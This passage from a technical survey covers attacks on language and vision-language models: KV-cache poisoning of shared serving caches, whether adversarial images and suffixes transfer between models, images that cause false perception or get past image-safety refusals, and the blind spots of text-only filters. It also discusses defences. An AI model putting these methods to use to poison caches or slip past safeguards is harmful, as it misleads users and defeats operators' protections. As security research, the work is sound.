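Beyond the first layer, a token's key and value also depend on the text before it. Suppose the vector for the word "nest" in a visitor guide is (1, 0), and a higher second number pushes the model towards the answer "storks". All the guide's own words have the value (0, 0) in the first layer. If nothing comes before the guide, attention leaves the vector unchanged. If a hostile token with the value (0, 5) comes before the guide and gets 0.2 of the attention weight, attention adds (0, 1). The second layer then computes the key and value for "nest" from (1, 1). Deleting the hostile token afterwards doesn't change the cached key and value.

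The effect is large in real models. Zhang and colleagues, who described the HijackKV attack in July 2026, put different prefixes before a text and compared its cached states with those computed without a prefix. The keys differed by about 50% and the values by about 25%. In a separate test, noise that changed the cached states by 20% was enough to alter the model's output.

### What a cache lookup compares

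Ordinary prefix caching takes the preceding text into account. vLLM's *Automatic Prefix Caching*, the documentation of a popular open-source serving engine, explains how the software splits a prompt into blocks and computes an identifier for each:

$$I_n = \text{hash}(I_{n-1},\ \text{tokens in block } n,\ \text{extras})$$

Each identifier includes the previous one, so it depends on every token up to the end of its block. If an attacker sends hostile text followed by the guide, the guide's blocks get different identifiers from those in a clean prompt, and the clean prompt never loads the attacker's states. When two identifiers match, all the preceding text also matches, so the stored states are the ones the second prompt would have produced. The extras include a hash of any attached image, because every position of an image holds the same placeholder token.

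This protection depends on identifiers that attackers can't forge. In *Cache Me, Catch You*, Wu, Ying and colleagues (2026) found a collision in the weaker hash function that vLLM used at the time, after searching for about 30 minutes on two processor cores. The collision made the service load the states of a malicious system prompt. They also found that vLLM's image hash covered the pixel data but not the image's size or colour palette, so two different pictures could share an identifier. vLLM has since adopted fixes for these flaws.

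Prefix caching saves little work when documents move around. LMCache's *Accelerating OpenClaw Agents with CacheBlend* (2026), a blog post from a project that makes cache-sharing software, points out that retrieved documents can change position or disappear and return between turns. Any such change makes the cache unusable for all the tokens that follow. Position-independent reuse solves this by leaving the preceding text out of the comparison:

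$$I_n = \text{hash}(\text{tokens in block } n)$$

*CacheBlend* (2024) combines separately computed caches and recomputes a small fraction of the tokens using the text that now precedes them. The LMCache software offers this for any repeated chunk of text, according to its *CacheBlend* documentation. The recomputation is meant to restore accuracy, and earlier work treated the mismatch between stored and correct states as a problem of quality, not security.

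### From a hostile prefix to a clean prompt

Suppose a tourist office's assistant reuses caches in this way and shares them between users. An attacker submits a hostile prefix followed by an exact copy of a page from the visitor guide. The server computes keys and values for the whole prompt, splits them into chunks and indexes each chunk by the text it covers.

Later, a visitor asks which birds nest on the lake. The retrieval system adds the guide page, which mentions only herons. The server finds that page in its cache and loads the stored states instead of processing the page again, and the model answers "storks". The prefix's own states are not part of this prompt, and a filter that reads the prompt will find only a harmless question and a harmless document.

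The attacker types only tokens, but the visitor's own text would not produce these activations. If $d$ is the guide page, $p$ the prefix and $H_d(p, d)$ the activations at the page's positions, the attacker's reachable set is

$$R_{\text{reuse}} = \{H_d(p, d) : p \text{ is a text that the service accepts}\}$$

This set is small compared with the set available through an image. A prefix of 32 tokens from a vocabulary of 128,000 carries about 540 bits, less than a quarter of what the pixels of one image patch carry at ε = 8/255. The attack's main advantage is therefore concealment, although making a model give a short false answer doesn't require much control.

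### HijackKV's threat model and results

HijackKV uses GCG to find the prefix. The search solves

$$p^* = \arg\min_p \; -\log P\big(\tilde{r} \mid d, q, \text{cache}(d \mid p)\big)$$

where $q$ is the question the attacker expects, $\tilde{r}$ is the false answer and $\text{cache}(d \mid p)$ holds the states of the document when the prefix comes before it. For each candidate, the attacker's software computes these states, discards those of the prefix and measures how likely the false answer becomes for a clean prompt.

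The attacker does this on their own machine, with a copy of the target model or a substitute. They can't add text to the victim's prompt and interact with the service only as an ordinary user. They must know that the service shares caches between users and matches them by text alone, but they don't need to know the exact wording of the victim's question. The attack still succeeded 94.0% of the time on reworded questions.

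Zhang and colleagues used 200 questions from each of four datasets, two of them medical, and had a language model invent a plausible false answer to each. They tested three models with about 8 billion parameters. By default, the attacker's cache supplied 30% of the victim's context, and the system recomputed 10% of that part. One system recomputed nothing and another picked tokens at random. EPIC recomputes the first tokens of each chunk, while CacheBlend picks those whose keys and values diverge most. The table gives averages over all models and datasets:

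| System | Correct answers without an attack | Answer changed by the attack | Attacker's answer given |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reuse | 79% | – | – |
| Reuse, nothing recomputed | 62% | 98% | 96% |
| Reuse, random tokens recomputed | 69% | 93% | 90% |
| EPIC | 74% | 93% | 87% |
| CacheBlend | 75% | 93% | 88% |

The paper reports an average success rate of 94% in a single attempt. That matches the average of the third column, which counts any changed answer. The average is 90% by the stricter measure, which requires the model to give the attacker's answer.

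These results depend on the optimised prefix. In a comparison on Llama-3.1-8B, the optimised prefix worked every time, while random prefixes of the same length never did. A plain instruction to give the false answer worked 17.5% of the time, and a longer passage of ordinary misinformation worked 23.5% of the time, so even an attacker with no technical skill could have some effect.

Further tests used Llama-3.1-8B and questions from HotpotQA, one of the four datasets. The table shows how often the model gave the attacker's answer:

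| Setting | Nothing recomputed | Random | EPIC | CacheBlend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 100% | 94% | 85% | 89% |
| Attacker's cache supplies 10% of the context | 81% | 61% | 53% | 71% |
| System recomputes 50% of the cached part | – | 31% | 49% | 38% |
| 1,024 unrelated tokens before the question | 63% | 48% | 58% | 52% |
| 2,048 unrelated tokens before the question | 48% | 46% | 48% | 46% |
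| Prefix used on Llama-3.3-70B instead | 37% | 35% | 37% | 38% |

The paper describes the second row as a cache hit rate of 10%, meaning that a tenth of the victim's context came from the attacker's cache. The rate is not the share of victims who loaded the cache, since every figure in the table assumes that the victim did.

Recomputing half of the cached tokens lowered the average attack success rate to 39%. At that level, choosing tokens at random worked better than either of the purpose-built methods, perhaps because those methods were designed to restore accuracy, not to remove an attack. Recomputation also seems to do more than reduce the share of poisoned context. The three recomputing systems averaged 39% when heavy recomputation left 15% of the context poisoned, but 78% when light recomputation left 18% poisoned. (The paper gives the latter share as 14%, but its settings imply 18%.)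 An attacker can respond by simulating recomputation during the search, which raised success by up to 19 percentage points.

The unrelated tokens simulate a longer conversation separating the poisoned document from the question. They weakened the attack but also made the task harder, since accuracy without cache reuse fell from 73% to 65% at 2,048 tokens.

On Llama-3.2-1B, a prefix prepared on the wrong model still changed 92% of answers, but it produced the attacker's answer only about 16% of the time.

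### Getting the poisoned state into the cache

The experiments assume that the cache holds the attacker's version of the document. In a real service, a popular document will often already have a clean entry, while an obscure one is easier to poison but less likely to reach a victim. Zhang and colleagues consider the attack most practical for moderately popular material, such as shared code files or the instruction files that agents load.

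An attacker can use response times to guess whether a document is already in the cache. In a preliminary test, guesses based on one query were right 81.4% of the time. But sending the document to check can cache a clean copy, which blocks the attack. Popular documents are also hard to replace if the server clears space by discarding whatever has gone longest without a request.

Systems that encode each document separately before storing it are much less exposed, because the model computes the document's states without any user's text before it. It is unclear how many commercial services combine position-independent cache reuse with sharing between users, so the results don't show how many people are at risk.

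### Reused reasoning

In HijackKV, the influence of the earlier text is a side effect that the system's designers try to correct. Some newer systems use this influence deliberately, saving the cache of a model's past reasoning because states that reflect earlier steps can help with later questions. Zhu, Jung and Szyller attacked a system of this kind in *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks via Reused KV Cache of Reasoning* (October 2026).

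The attacker uses ordinary chat to get the model to write misleading reasoning followed by a harmless-looking response. The system discards the reasoning but keeps the response and its cache, which the model computed with the reasoning in its context. When another user asks a similar question, the system retrieves the response and loads that cache.

This attack needs no gradients and no copy of the model. On three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, it succeeded 40% to 79% of the time when the victim asked exactly the question the attacker had prepared for. The tests covered science questions and programming tasks. For the programming tasks, the generated code had to run and behave as the attacker intended. HijackKV succeeded 2% to 68% of the time and did better in only one of the nine tests. It also took about 800 seconds to prepare each example, compared with about 10 seconds for this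 attack. However, Zhu and colleagues gave HijackKV a shorter search than its creators had used, and the programming tasks required much more output than a one-word answer.

The two attacks also differ in how much they hide. HijackKV reuses a genuine document, whereas the retained response in the reasoning attack contains the false answer or faulty behaviour in plain text. The reasoning attack relies heavily on this visible text. When the researchers planted misleading reasoning but let the model write the response freely, success rates were only 0% to 29%. The discarded reasoning also contributed to the attack. The researchers compared two caches of the same response, and the one computed after the misleading reasoning worked better in every test than the one computed without it.

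Success fell to between 16% and 46% when victims asked related questions and the system had to retrieve the cache itself. Even these rates may overstate the attack's success, because the store appears to have contained only the attacker's entries. A safety classifier flagged 1% of the retained responses, but it was trained to detect prompt injection, not wrong answers. Zhu and colleagues recommend checking all the text that contributed to a cache, including the reasoning that the system discards, before storing the cache.

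### Overwriting a cache

An attacker with access to the server can skip the prefix and change the cache directly. *Whose Narrative is it Anyway?* (Ganesh, Iyer and Sankar Ananthan, November 2025) describes an attack called History Swapping, which replaces part of a model's cache in the middle of an answer. The researchers asked Qwen3 models about making espresso, then overwrote the most recent part of the cache with states from a text about the life of a star.

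The topic changed in 64 of 324 runs, and only in runs that overwrote every layer. The settings imply that there were 108 such runs, so about 59% of them changed topic. The result wasn't easy to control. In one series on an 8-billion-parameter model, replacing 25% of the cache changed the topic about 800 tokens later, replacing 50% made the model repeat itself, and replacing 75% changed the topic at once.

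History Swapping writes directly to the cache, using values from a real run of the model rather than from an unconstrained search. The attacker must be able to read and write the cache in storage or intercept it between machines, whereas HijackKV and the reasoning attack require only an ordinary account.

### Caches passed between agents

Some systems let agents send each other their caches instead of writing messages, which saves computation but leaves less text to inspect. In *When Latent Agents Lie*, Brito and Baquero (2026) studied agents that send a short visible message along with their full cache. An attacker with the model's weights cut the receiving agent's accuracy from 32.3% to 7.7% by altering only the cache, and a filter for unusually large values caught nothing. In *Out of Sight, Not Out of Mind*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026) likewise reproduced the effects of hostile text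 without reusing the text, and did the most damage where one agent handed its cache to another. An agent's safety training may also fail if another model has read the text for it. In *Latent-in-the-Middle*, Baser, Jain and colleagues (2026) tested a model that followed only 0.4% of injected instructions when it read them itself, but up to 44.2% when it received a converted cache from a smaller model.

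### Defences for stored states

Zhang and colleagues advise operators to recompute the states that most affect the answer and compress the rest, so that most of what the model uses comes from the user's prompt. Recomputing the 20% of tokens that received the most attention from the question lowered the attack's success rate to 49.5%, compared with 73.0% for a combination of EPIC and CacheBlend with similar overhead. At 80%, both approaches lowered it to between 11% and 13%, but the overhead of recomputation was then about 3.5 times as high, and little of the saving from reuse remained.

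They also suggest refusing reuse when recomputed states differ too much from the stored ones, but they didn't test this. The right threshold may be hard to find. Harmless reuse already changes keys by about half, so a strict limit could reject many legitimate entries.

Deleting cache entries that receive little attention doesn't work well as a defence, because the poisoned entries receive a lot. Two existing defences removed half of the cache, and the attack still succeeded 79% of the time. After ordinary cache compression, it succeeded 97% of the time.

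A simpler solution is to encode each shared document on its own and never store states that a model computed after a user's text. This requires a separate processing step for each document, but the server can still reuse the result wherever the document appears. It wouldn't suit systems that reuse reasoning, which rely on the earlier context.

Operators can also limit who shares a cache. vLLM lets them add a secret value, called a salt, to the first block's identifier, so that only requests with the same salt can share entries. This keeps out strangers but not a malicious colleague who uses the same salt. Song, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Preserving Provenance in Shared KV Caches for LLM Serving*, examined three connectors that link vLLM to a cache shared by several servers and found that none passed on the salt. The connectors also left out the model's version and any adapter, a small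 set of extra weights that customises a model. In one test without any attacker, loading states from the wrong adapter reduced accuracy from 94% to 64%. Song and colleagues propose that the identifier should include everything that affects the stored state or who may use it. Since the preceding text affects the stored state, the identifier would have to include that text too, as it does in prefix caching.

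Agents that exchange caches can sign them. In tests by Brito and Baquero, a signature check accepted all 774 genuine caches and rejected all 295 altered ones, but it can't detect a compromised agent that signs a malicious cache. *KVMARK* (Beheshti and Xu, 2026) instead hides a secret pattern in the cache's numbers, and its check worked in all 1,500 handoffs tested. Both methods reveal changes made after a cache was computed. They wouldn't stop HijackKV, because the server computes the poisoned states itself and nobody alters them afterwards.

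## When an attack carries over to other models

An attacker who can't inspect a commercial model can prepare an attack on a surrogate, a model whose weights are public. The attack transfers if it also works on the target. In 2023, Zou and colleagues showed that text suffixes generated with GCG on open models also jailbroke GPT-4, Claude 2 and Bard. Jailbreak images almost never transferred between vision-language models in a large 2024 study, even though researchers had long known that altered images can transfer between image classifiers.

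### Eight models but not a ninth

In *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models* (2024), Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues attacked and tested more than 40 open models. Most came from Prismatic, a suite that combines a few image encoders and language models in many ways, so the researchers could vary one component at a time. In each search, they looked for a single image that raised the probability of answers to many requests that were both harmful and useful. Claude 3 Opus then scored the answers.

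The search for a jailbreak image always succeeded on the model it attacked, in fewer than 500 steps, but the image had little or no effect on any other model. Sharing an encoder or a language model made no difference. Preparing one image on eight models took about as many steps as preparing it on one, and the image jailbroke all eight but failed on every model outside the group.

Attack images carried over only between closely related models. Schaeffer and colleagues took four existing Prismatic models, trained from the same starting weights on overlapping data, and attacked one of them. Scores on the other three rose from about 15% to between 40% and 60%, compared with about 87.5% on the attacked model. Further training also weakened the attack, and an image prepared after one pass through the training data had lost most of its effect by the third. An image prepared on eight close relatives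 of a target model, however, worked almost as well as possible on the target.

Even this attack failed to transfer to one related model. Its developers had first trained the projector alone, with the language model frozen, and then trained both together. In the other models, both were trained together from the start. That single difference blocked transfer, which suggests that the projector is what stops attacks from transferring.

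The results for shared encoders also suggest this. Training changed a Prismatic model's projector and language model but not its encoder, so two models with the same encoder feed identical vectors into their projectors when given the same image. Yet vectors that jailbroke one model had no effect on the other.

Schaeffer and colleagues suspected that images give the search too many options. A vocabulary of 160,000 tokens allows about 10^104 suffixes of 20 tokens, but there are about 10^1,900,000 possible images of the size they used. If a huge number of images work on the attacked models, nothing in the search favors one that also works on other models.

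### Two networks that compute the same function

Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, proposed a different answer. They argue that attacks on the data a model receives can transfer, whereas attacks on its internal representation usually can't. Their proof uses two simple networks. The first turns an input $x$ into a vector $\phi(x)$ of $H$ numbers and multiplies it with a fixed vector $w$:

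$$f(x) = w \cdot \phi(x)$$

The second network stores the same information in different coordinates, given by an invertible matrix $Q$:

$$\tilde{\phi}(x) = Q^{-1}\phi(x), \qquad \tilde{w} = Q^{T}w$$

The two changes cancel out, so both networks give the same output for every input. Any change to the input therefore changes both outputs equally. If the attacker instead adds the same vector δ to each network's internal representation, the first output changes by $w \cdot \delta$ and the second by $w \cdot (Q\delta)$.

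Suppose $\phi(x)$ is (2, 5) and $w$ is (1, 0), so the output is 2. A second network, rotated by a quarter turn, has the representation (5, −2) and the fixed vector (0, −1), and its output is also 2.

| Attack | First network | Second network |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 2 |
| Change the input so that $\phi$ becomes (3, 5) | 3 | 3 |
| Add (1, 0) to the representation | 3 | 2 |
| Add (1, −1) to the representation | 3 | 3 |

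The third row shows a representation attack that fails to transfer, and the last row shows one that transfers even though the networks have different coordinates. Gupta and colleagues write that the harm is equal if and only if $w^TQ = w^T$, but that condition is necessary only if the harm must be equal for every δ. For a single δ, $w \cdot (Q\delta) = w \cdot \delta$ is enough. An attacker who can inspect both networks can search for such a δ.

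An attacker who knows only the first network will do best, for a given length of δ, by pushing along $w$. Gupta and colleagues calculate how much of the effect survives if $Q$ is a random rotation or reflection. The transfer ratio is

$$R = \frac{w \cdot (Qw)}{\|w\|^2}$$

Its average is zero, because the second output is as likely to move in the wrong direction as in the right one. Its average size, ignoring the sign, is

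$$E|R| \approx \sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi H}}$$

With 4,096 dimensions, the average size of $R$ is about 0.012, so the second output typically moves 1.2% as far as the first. This average is inversely proportional to the square root of the dimension, so four times as many dimensions halve it. The paper describes the harm as falling exponentially with dimension, which is true of the probability of a large ratio but not of the average. At 4,096 dimensions, the chance that $R$ exceeds 0.1 in size is less than three in a billion.

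The same geometric model can explain the attacks on eight language models at once. Random directions in 4,096 dimensions are nearly perpendicular, so one vector can push each of eight unrelated networks with about 35% of the strength it would have if aimed at that network alone. It would move a ninth network only about 1.2% as far as a vector aimed at that network would.

Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that real networks are not random rotations of one another. The proof shows that two models can behave identically and still each be immune to representation attacks built against the other, but experiments are needed to measure how often this happens.

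### Classifiers, free vectors and text suffixes

Gupta and colleagues first trained ten copies of a small image classifier that differed only in their random seeds. Pixel changes that made one copy mistake a certain class for another worked about as well, or slightly worse, on the rest. Changes to the activations at an internal layer worked on the attacked copy but mostly failed on the others. Attacks on the first layer occasionally transferred, perhaps because the copies had not diverged much by that layer. Larger changes didn't improve transfer, and neither did using up to seven copies to prepare an attack.

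In a test on language models, researchers trained 80 free vectors to make one model answer harmful requests, then placed the same vectors in front of requests to other models whose activations had the same length. The vectors rarely had any effect on the other models. However, these attacks were unstable, and their success varied widely even on the model they were made for.

Text attacks were also tested on 16 Prismatic models. Each GCG suffix was prepared on two models and tried on the other 14. Success rates for a single suffix ranged from 0% to 100%. They tended to be higher when the target's language model came from the same family as those of the two models used to prepare the suffix. The image encoder made little difference, which is unsurprising because the models received no images. Text jailbreaks can therefore transfer within a suite where image jailbreaks don't, though some of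 these models had closely related language models.

The free vectors did transfer between versions of the same model. Gupta and colleagues fine-tuned a Llama 3 model with 3 billion parameters on three datasets and saved 13 versions, including the original. Vectors made for one version often worked just as well on another. The average cosine similarity between activations was above 0.9 for every pair of these versions, compared with less than 0.05 for models trained independently by different developers.

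A second measure, centred kernel alignment (CKA), separated related from unrelated models less clearly. It compares how the activations for a set of inputs relate to one another in each model, and it ignores rotations. Fine-tuned relatives scored above 0.99. Some pairs of unrelated models scored about as high, while others scored about 0.4. Two networks like those in the proof would score 1 on CKA if $Q$ were a rotation, even though a vector written into one would usually fail in the other. For a direct write to carry over, the models therefore need matching coordinates as well as similar structure.

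Gupta and colleagues discuss the idea that large models are converging on similar representations. If those representations converge only up to a rotation, free vectors still won't transfer without a way to translate between them.

In a last experiment, Gupta and colleagues skipped the encoder and projector and adjusted the image vectors at the language model's input. These attacks transferred between vision-language models, even though the models' projectors turned the same ordinary image into vectors with little in common. The language models apparently responded similarly to the same vectors. Like the free vectors, this attack requires the attacker to write vectors directly into the model.

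### Pixels are shared input too

The proof applies to image jailbreaks only by analogy. Every vision-language model accepts the same pixels, so changing them is an attack on shared data under the proof's definition. Gupta and colleagues treat pixels as shared data for classifiers, but for vision-language models they treat text as the data and compare an image to a brain implant that alters the model's activations.

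The analogy reasonably describes how image vectors enter the language model. But in the proof, the attacker adds the same vector to both networks, whereas two models that receive the same altered image each compute their own vectors from it. If the two models computed the same function of the pixels, the attack would transfer perfectly, whatever coordinates they used internally.

The failure must therefore come from a difference in how the models respond to the altered image, even if they respond similarly to ordinary ones. A likely reason is that projectors learn from ordinary pictures. Training pushes two projectors to handle a photograph of a heron in compatible ways, but it doesn't do the same for pixel patterns that never occur in photographs, which a jailbreak search can exploit.

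Jailbreak images also failed to transfer between Chameleon models, which turn images into tokens instead of using a projector, so projectors can't fully explain why transfer fails. Gupta and colleagues suspect that Chameleon models also represent images differently from one another, but they didn't test this.

The paper also lists published image attacks that do transfer to other models. Some put recognisable content into the image, some only make the output more toxic, and some aim for one specific answer instead of making the model comply with any harmful request. The paper does not establish which of these differences matters for transfer.

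### Changing what commercial models see

Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026), in *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, showed that one kind of image attack transfers well to commercial models. Their images make a model perceive something false, and the model then answers honestly about what it perceives. The attack needs only public versions of CLIP. The search solves

$$\max_x \sum_{f \in E} \text{sim}\big(f(x), f(\text{target})\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|x - x_0\|_\infty \le \varepsilon$$

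where $E$ is a set of CLIP encoders, $x_0$ is the original image and the target is another image or a piece of text. The objective contains no projector and no language model, so the search can't exploit the peculiarities of either.

In one test, the researchers altered eight photographs of well-documented events, including the Apollo 11 moon landing, to match the text "fake news". They asked each model five times whether each event was real. In another, they altered portraits of ten public figures so that each figure would pass for each of the other nine. Both tests used ε = 8/255.

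| Model | Called the event fake | Named the attacker's chosen person | Failed to name the real person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.2 | 97.5% | 54.4% | 95.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 67.5% | – | – |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 67.5% | 35.6% | 95.6% |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 47.5% | 48.9% | 87.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 37.5% | – | – |
| Gemini | 100% | 22.2% | 84.4% |

(The Gemini results come from two models, 3 Pro Image Preview in the first test and 3.1 Pro in the second.)

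GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 decline to identify people in portraits, so the portrait tests can't show whether the attack works on them. But when the researchers altered a screenshot of an actor's obituary to resemble Elon Musk, both models named Musk every time, although the article's text named the actor.

An attacker can also get past a safety policy by making a model misidentify an image. Zhang and colleagues altered explicit images so that models would identify them as dolls or teddy bears. Three image generators refused to redraw any of the originals but accepted 70% to 100% of the altered versions, depending on the generator and the toy. Across the tests on identity and explicit content, the attacks succeeded 22% to 100% of the time.

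The attack needs a fairly large perturbation. At ε = 4/255, models almost never named the attacker's chosen person, but at 16/255 they did so 56% to 78% of the time. Prominent text also made attacks harder. Altering only the photograph in a news article failed on every model, and pictures of medicine boxes required 32/255, a change that a person may well notice.

Even complete control over what a model perceives doesn't let an attacker dictate every answer. Grok can search the web, so a picture can't make it say that a living person died today. An attacker who wants to spread that claim has to get the model to disregard what it knows, or ask a vaguer question and let readers draw the wrong conclusion.

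### Higher success rates in September and October

Later attacks transferred better with the same kind of surrogate. In *One Attack to Fool Them All*, Nie, Zhang and colleagues (September 2026) prepared images on three CLIP encoders and tested them on 24 models. At ε = 16/255, the images succeeded 77.1% of the time on average across ten commercial models, including 77.2% on GPT-5.4 and 81.6% on Claude 4.6. Two earlier methods averaged 36.2% and 44.0% with the same three encoders, so poor transfer in older experiments was partly due to weaker methods of searching for adversarial images.

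The victim model captioned both the altered image and the target picture, and an attack counted as successful if a language model scored the captions' similarity above 0.5. This measures whether the victim describes roughly the intended scene, without requiring exact words. The altered images also made models worse at answering specific questions, reducing average accuracy on VQA v2 from 60.7% to 16.1% across six models. More reasoning did not reliably protect against the attack. On GPT-5.5, the success rate rose from 64% without reasoning to 70% with high reasoning effort.

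*Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy, 2026) uses an open model's answers to find the parts of a picture where changes would matter most. It then optimises the image on eight encoders, without querying the commercial model. Its criterion is looser, with a threshold of 0.3, but it also counts how many of three keywords for the target scene appear in the model's description.

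| Model | Score of at least 0.3 | At least one keyword | All three keywords |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 93% | 88% | 19% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 81% | 81% | 16% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64% | 73% | 10% |

The models usually detected something like the attacker's scene but seldom all of its main elements. A high transfer rate for perception therefore doesn't mean that the attacker controls the details.

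Transfer also varied between targets. One earlier method succeeded 96% of the time on GPT-5 but only 9% on Claude Sonnet 4.6. Nie and colleagues measured 42.8% for the same method on Claude 4.6, despite using a stricter threshold. The two studies used different surrogates and may have tested different versions of Claude, so one attack's failure is weak evidence that a model is robust.

### Shared features and model-specific coordinates

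Zhang and colleagues reconcile the results by distinguishing attacks according to what they change. They argue that images that cause misrecognition transfer because many encoders share the relevant features, while jailbreaks and injected commands transfer unreliably. Together with the work of Gupta and colleagues, this suggests that a hidden command depends instead on how one model's projector and language model handle particular vectors.

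The appearance of the perturbations supports the first half. When Zhang and colleagues started from random noise and altered it to match the text "Elon Musk is smoking", a smoking figure and fragments of the words became visible. Grok then turned the noise into a realistic picture of Musk smoking. Google's reverse image search also returned results about the wrong person when given altered portraits. Zhang and colleagues call the shared features low-level in one place and semantic concepts in another, but the visible figure fits "semantic concepts" better.

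Nie and colleagues found more direct evidence by using CKA to compare two CLIP encoders with the image encoders of two open models, LLaVA-1.6 and InternVL-3.5. The late layers had similar structure, and in some cases the similarity was higher before the final layer than at it. CKA ignores rotation, which is a drawback for predicting whether free vectors transfer. That matters less here because each victim model's encoder converts the pixels into its own coordinates, which its projector has been trained to use. The attacker only has to move the image towards a concept that both encoders represent.

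The CKA comparison covers only two open victim models, and outsiders don't know which encoders the commercial models use. Some may be derived from CLIP, in which case the results would show transfer between related models. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy also found that ten encoders focused on quite different parts of the same picture, so shared concepts don't imply that models focus on the same parts of an image.

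The explanation based on too much freedom has less support. Perception attacks transferred better with a larger pixel budget, even though a larger budget gives the search more freedom and should therefore make transfer worse. In Nie and colleagues' tests on six commercial models, average success rose from 47.7% at 8/255 to 81.4% at 16/255. Freedom may still be a problem for jailbreaks, where a search through the whole model has many more ways to find a solution that works only on that model.

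### Exact commands and readable text

In September, *Repeat-After-Me* (Chen, Tsai and colleagues, 2026) tested the second half of the reconciliation. To succeed, an image had to make an agent reveal private data or issue a particular command to a software tool while the user asked for something unrelated. Two existing attacks that prepare pixel changes on surrogate models never succeeded against open or commercial models.

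Chen and colleagues suggest that the number of possible outputs may affect whether an attack carries over. A classifier with 1,000 classes has 1,000 possible answers, but a model with a vocabulary of 262,000 tokens can write about 10⁵⁴ different ten-token texts. An image that pushes the output in roughly the right direction can change a classifier's label but still fail to make a language model write an exact command.

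Their own attack overcame this difficulty by putting a line of readable text in the image. It succeeded at least 47% of the time on commercial models and 82% on open ones. Part of that success came from adjusting the wording to the target's responses, which isn't transfer, but a single attempt without adjustment still produced the tool command 31.7% of the time on average. The required output was just as exact as for the pixel attacks, but the text could carry over because all these models can read text in images.

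Whether an attack transfers therefore probably depends on how the image expresses it, rather than on whether it targets perception or gives a command. A command can transfer if the image expresses it in a form that many models recognise, but it usually fails if it depends on a pattern that only the surrogate responds to. This would also explain why images that merely make answers more toxic transfer better than full jailbreaks, since many models might pick up a hostile theme from an image.

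Some image attacks have carried over to other models. The images that Han and colleagues prepared to control a web agent's clicks sometimes worked on other model families. *Jailbreak Connectivity* (2026) reports that images prepared on an open model bypassed the safeguards of Gemini 3.1 Pro. *Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes a method that constrains the search for an attack image to favour features that should work on many models.

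### Results that would refute the reconciliation

A jailbreak image that worked on many unrelated models would be strong evidence against the reconciliation, but only if it contained no readable text or recognisable theme. If the image worked by making models see a harmless scene, it would be another case of false perception.

The existing studies can't show whether transfer depends on the attack's aim or on the choice of surrogate, because they differ in both. Schaeffer and colleagues optimised images through whole models and looked for harmful answers, while Zhang and colleagues optimised them on encoders alone and looked for false descriptions.

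A better experiment would optimize two images against the same complete models, including the language model, with the same pixel budget and search effort. One image would aim to cause a false description and the other a jailbreak. If both transferred equally badly, the advantage of perception attacks would come from leaving the language model out of the search, and the aim would matter little. If only the false description transferred, there would be much stronger evidence that the aim explains the difference in transfer.

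The claim about coordinates could be wrong even if the rest of the account is right. It would be wrong if free vectors regularly worked across models whose activations had a cosine similarity near zero, unless the attacker had prepared the vectors on both models or translated them first. It would also be wrong if a set of models had closely matching activations but resisted each other's vectors.

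## What text safeguards miss and what can protect the vector channels

An attack image has to get past a model's safeguards as well as influence the model. Developers designed many of these safeguards for text, and they can fail against images in two ways. A filter may never examine the image, or the image may not trigger the refusals that the model learned from text. Extending the filter to images addresses only the first failure.

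### Filters that check only words

A keyword filter searches the prompt for forbidden words. A classifier filter is a separate model that estimates whether the prompt is harmful. Either filter, if it checks only the text, covers seven of the 583 positions in the heron example and gives the same result no matter how an attacker alters the photograph.

A perplexity check looks for improbable text by computing

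$$\text{PPL} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log P(x_i \mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})\right)$$

where $x_i$ is the $i$-th of $n$ tokens. If the model gives every token a probability of 1/20, the perplexity is 20. The formula needs a probability for each token, but LLaVA's image vectors have none. Chameleon's image codes do have probabilities, but there the attack images scored lower than ordinary ones.

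Some classifiers also accept images. *Which Image Property Carries the Jailbreak?* (2026) names Llama Guard 3 Vision, which classifies the safety of both prompts and responses. Such classifiers improve coverage but may still miss an attack, because hidden commands usually depend on how one model responds to particular vectors. A classifier with different weights may detect only the image's visible subject, such as a heron. If the classifier's weights are public, the attacker can also search for an image that carries the command and still gets a low risk score from the classifier.

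### A blank image can change what a model refuses

In refusal training, developers fine-tune a model on harmful requests paired with refusals. This changes the model's weights, so images can't bypass it the way they bypass a text filter. But a model that learned to refuse from text examples may not refuse reliably when the input includes image vectors.

Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *A Blank Image Moves the Refusal Threshold of Vision-Language Models*, attached a plain white image to 655 harmful requests and 1,319 harmless ones that sounded risky. They tested 17 open models, five of them with reasoning both on and off, which made 22 settings. For each setting they computed a refusal threshold:

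$$c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\big(z(H) + z(F)\big)$$

$H$ and $F$ are the shares of harmful and harmless requests that the model refused, and $z$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. A lower $c$ means that the model refuses more. Without an image, one LLaVA-1.5 model refused 61.8% of the harmful requests and 20.9% of the harmless ones, so $c$ was 0.25. With the white image, it refused 29.3% and 4.8%, and $c$ rose to 1.10. The model refused both kinds of request less often but distinguished between them about as well as before.

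The threshold clearly changed in 17 of the 22 settings. The model refused less in seven, which helps an attacker, and more in ten. For example, Qwen3-VL-2B refused 74.1% of the harmless requests with the image and 40.0% without it. Ordinary photographs had similar effects. Neutral text of the same length did not reproduce the effect in 11 of the 15 settings where Zhang and colleagues could make a clear comparison.

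In Qwen3-VL-8B, they also took the average change that the white image causes in the activation just before the answer begins. Adding this change to requests without an image raised refusals of harmless requests from 44 to 65 out of 100. Subtracting it from requests with the image lowered refusals from 81 to 64. Random changes of the same size had no clear effect, so in this model the image acts partly through that activation. A filter for harmful pictures can't prevent this, because a white image contains nothing to flag.

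*Harnessing Textual Refusal Directions for Multimodal Safety* (2026) found that safe and unsafe images both moved activations strongly along the direction associated with refusal, so the direction couldn't separate them. After this shared effect was estimated from neutral images and removed, the direction separated them much better.

### Does the picture's content matter?

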